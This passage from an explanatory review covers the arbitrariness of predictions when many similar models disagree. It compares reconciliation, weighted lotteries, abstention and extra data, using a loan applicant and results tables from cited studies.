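Behzad and colleagues claim two further advantages. In their tests, replacing two or three models with random guessing badly damaged a majority vote, while the reconciled model held up until no real models were left. This matters little for a Rashomon set, which excludes such poor models by definition. They also prove that if one model is accurate for a minority group, reconciliation will make the other nearly as accurate for it, provided the group makes up at least √(4ε + 3α) of the population. With the values in their experiments, ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, that threshold is 97%, so the proof does not apply to any minority at those settings.

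### Resolving conflict across a whole set

Haghighat and colleagues (2026) developed three methods for larger sets of models:

- **Outlier correction** finds past cases whose outcomes contradict a confident average prediction, and changes the recorded outcomes.
- **Local patching** looks at past cases similar to a new person. If a model's errors on them mostly run in one direction, it shifts the model's prediction for her the other way.
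- **Pairwise reconciliation** starts with the two models that disagree most. It moves the less accurate one towards both the actual outcomes and the average of all the models, but only if this reduces its error on past cases. It then applies the same shift to new people about whom the two models disagree in the same direction.

Pairwise reconciliation reduced disagreement the most. In the table, two models disagree about a person if their probabilities differ by more than 0.05, and the changes in accuracy are relative to averaging all 25 models.

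| Dataset | Accuracy, best single model | Accuracy, pairwise reconciliation | Reduction in disagreement, pairwise reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Adult | +0.4% | +0.3% | 99.7% |
| COMPAS | +0.4% | −0.7% | 99.8% |
| Moving home | −0.1% | +1.0% | 90.5% |
| Long commutes | +2.6% | +2.6% | 96.1% |

Nearly all the conflict disappeared, with little or no loss of accuracy. On three of the four datasets, though, picking the best single model would have given accuracy at least as high.

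Local patching alone reduced disagreement by 19–40% and lowered accuracy on every dataset. Haghighat and colleagues suspect that the five past cases they compared each person with were too few. Adding outlier correction made pairwise reconciliation less effective, and disagreement fell by only 57–67%.

Outlier correction is also hard to justify where outcomes are noisy. If 10% of borrowers with the same credit file default, those defaults contradict a confident prediction of repayment. Relabeling them as repayments would make the models agree, but only by training them on data in which such borrowers never default.

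The large reductions in disagreement also need careful interpretation, because moving models towards their average makes them agree almost automatically. Replacing all 25 with that average would remove every disagreement. Agreement within one reconciled set does not show whether a new set of models, reconciled in the same way, would give the applicant the same result, which is what she needs to know.

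### Lotteries near the cut-off

If the lender can fund only some applicants, it can allocate part of the money by lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) tested several such lotteries on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. In their test, a support programme had places for a quarter of the people, and the places were meant for those who would be out of work for at least a year.

When every place went to the people with the highest predicted risks, 63.3% of places went to people who stayed out of work for a year, averaged over three model classes. A second method gave half the places to the people with the highest predicted risks and drew the other half by lottery from people around the cut-off, with better odds for those at higher risk. This lowered the figure by only 0.8 percentage points. The drop was small partly because the predictions were weak. About 44% of everyone in the data stayed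 out of work for a year, so even an ordinary lottery would have done fairly well.

Another version uses the conflict between models to set the odds:

1. Train 11 models on bootstrap samples, and let each select its highest-ranked quarter of people.
2. Give a place to everyone whom all 11 models select.
3. Draw the remaining places one at a time, weighting each person by the share of models that selected her.

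If 45 of 100 models selected the loan applicant, her weight would be 0.45 and her chance of a loan would be about 45%, depending on who else was in the draw. Her chance would also be 45% if the lender drew one model at random and used it for everyone, so the lottery barely changes her odds.

The next table shows the share of places that went to people who stayed out of work for at least a year. The two lotteries allocated the same number of places by chance.

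| Model class | Places allocated by lot | No lottery | Weighted by models' selections | Drawn near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

Using the models' selections lowered the success rate less in every case, especially with decision trees, which disagreed so much that three quarters of the places went into the draw. A third lottery, for people unlike most of those in the data, was less efficient, lowering the success rate by 0.4 to 0.7 points while allocating only 1–3% of places. In the later hospital simulation by Jain, Wang and colleagues, a lottery near the cut-off led to a loss of about one point.

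Lotteries can also make it less likely that every institution rejects the same person. In simulations with more than two decision makers, Jain, Creel and Wilson found that giving up about two points of expected success reduced the share of people rejected everywhere by more than 20%.

### Better data and features

None of these remedies gives the lender new information about the applicant. More records of borrowers like her, or a new feature such as her recent bank statements, might turn a 55 to 45 split into a 90 to 10 split, in either direction.

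George and colleagues tested whether developers can use regret to choose which records to collect. They started with half of each training set and added outcomes either for the people with the highest regret or for people chosen at random. On the breast cancer data, adding three cases chosen by regret made the model as accurate as it was with the full training set. Choosing by regret also helped on the bank data, but gave no consistent advantage on the sleep apnoea data. A lender would find this method harder to use, because it has to lend to a high-regret applicant to learn whether she repays.

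More data won't resolve every disagreement between models. If exactly 30% of people with the same file as the applicant default, and the threshold is also 30%, the models' estimates will keep falling on both sides of the threshold however many records the lender adds.

### Which sources each remedy addresses

| Remedy | Procedural sources | Irreducible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the seed | Not addressed | Hidden |
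| Voting or averaging across seeds and samples | Not addressed | Reduced |
| Voting or averaging across features and model classes | Reduced, for the options included | Reduced, if seeds and samples also vary |
| Abstention | Detected, if the models differ in these choices | Detected, if seeds and samples vary |
| Reconciliation | Reduced, if the models differ in these choices | Reduced, if seeds and samples vary |
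| Weighted lottery | Reflected in the odds, if the models differ in these choices | Reflected in the odds, if seeds and samples vary |
| More records of the same kind | Mostly not addressed | Reduced |
| New features | Changes the pipeline | Often reduced |

An ensemble accounts only for the choices that differ among its models. Suppose all 100 of the lender's models use the applicant's postcode, and only 20 in 100 would refuse her if they left it out. Training another thousand models that differ only in their random seeds would not reveal this. If half the models left the postcode out, about 38 of the 100 would refuse her, and the majority would approve her. The result would then depend on how many models of each kind the lender included, which is another procedural choice.

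Frohnapfel and colleagues found with decision trees that the way models differ matters more than how many there are. Apicella and colleagues found that some random parts of training cause more disagreement than others, and that the parts that produced the most good models did not necessarily produce the most disagreement.

### Costs and objections

Abstaining and sending the applicant's file to a loan officer leaves her result just as dependent on chance if the officers would also split 55 to 45 over her. Review is more useful if the officer can find out something that was not in the models' data, for example by phoning her about a missed payment. A lender could check how consistent its officers are by having two of them review some of the same files separately.

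Some groups may also wait for review more often than others. On Old Adult, Cooper's rule with random forests would set aside men's cases more than twice as often as women's. Cooper and colleagues argue that this can be better than making more arbitrary and less accurate predictions about one group. That depends on how the cases are handled after they are set aside. An applicant may benefit from a careful review, but she may lose the house she wanted to buy if the review delays the decision by three weeks.

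Ensembles are harder to explain than single models. The 55 models that refuse the applicant may do so for different reasons, but the lender has to tell her its main reasons. This is less of a problem for linear models, because averaging their weights gives another linear model that people can read. For other types of model, Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one simple model to imitate the reconciled predictions. But the simple model would only approximate those predictions, so it could refuse someone whom the reconciled models would approve.

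The amount of computing required depends on the kind of model. Cooper and colleagues trained several million small models in about ten hours of computing time. An ensemble of ten large image networks takes roughly ten times as much computing to train and run as one network. Riley and colleagues recommend 200 or more bootstrap models, but Lockfisch and colleagues consider that many largely infeasible for such networks.

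Random choice was the least popular option in the survey by Meyer and colleagues, so people may resent a lottery even if it costs little and gives fair odds. A lender could limit the lottery to applicants near the cut-off and publish the rules in advance, but nobody has tested whether these steps would make losing easier to accept.
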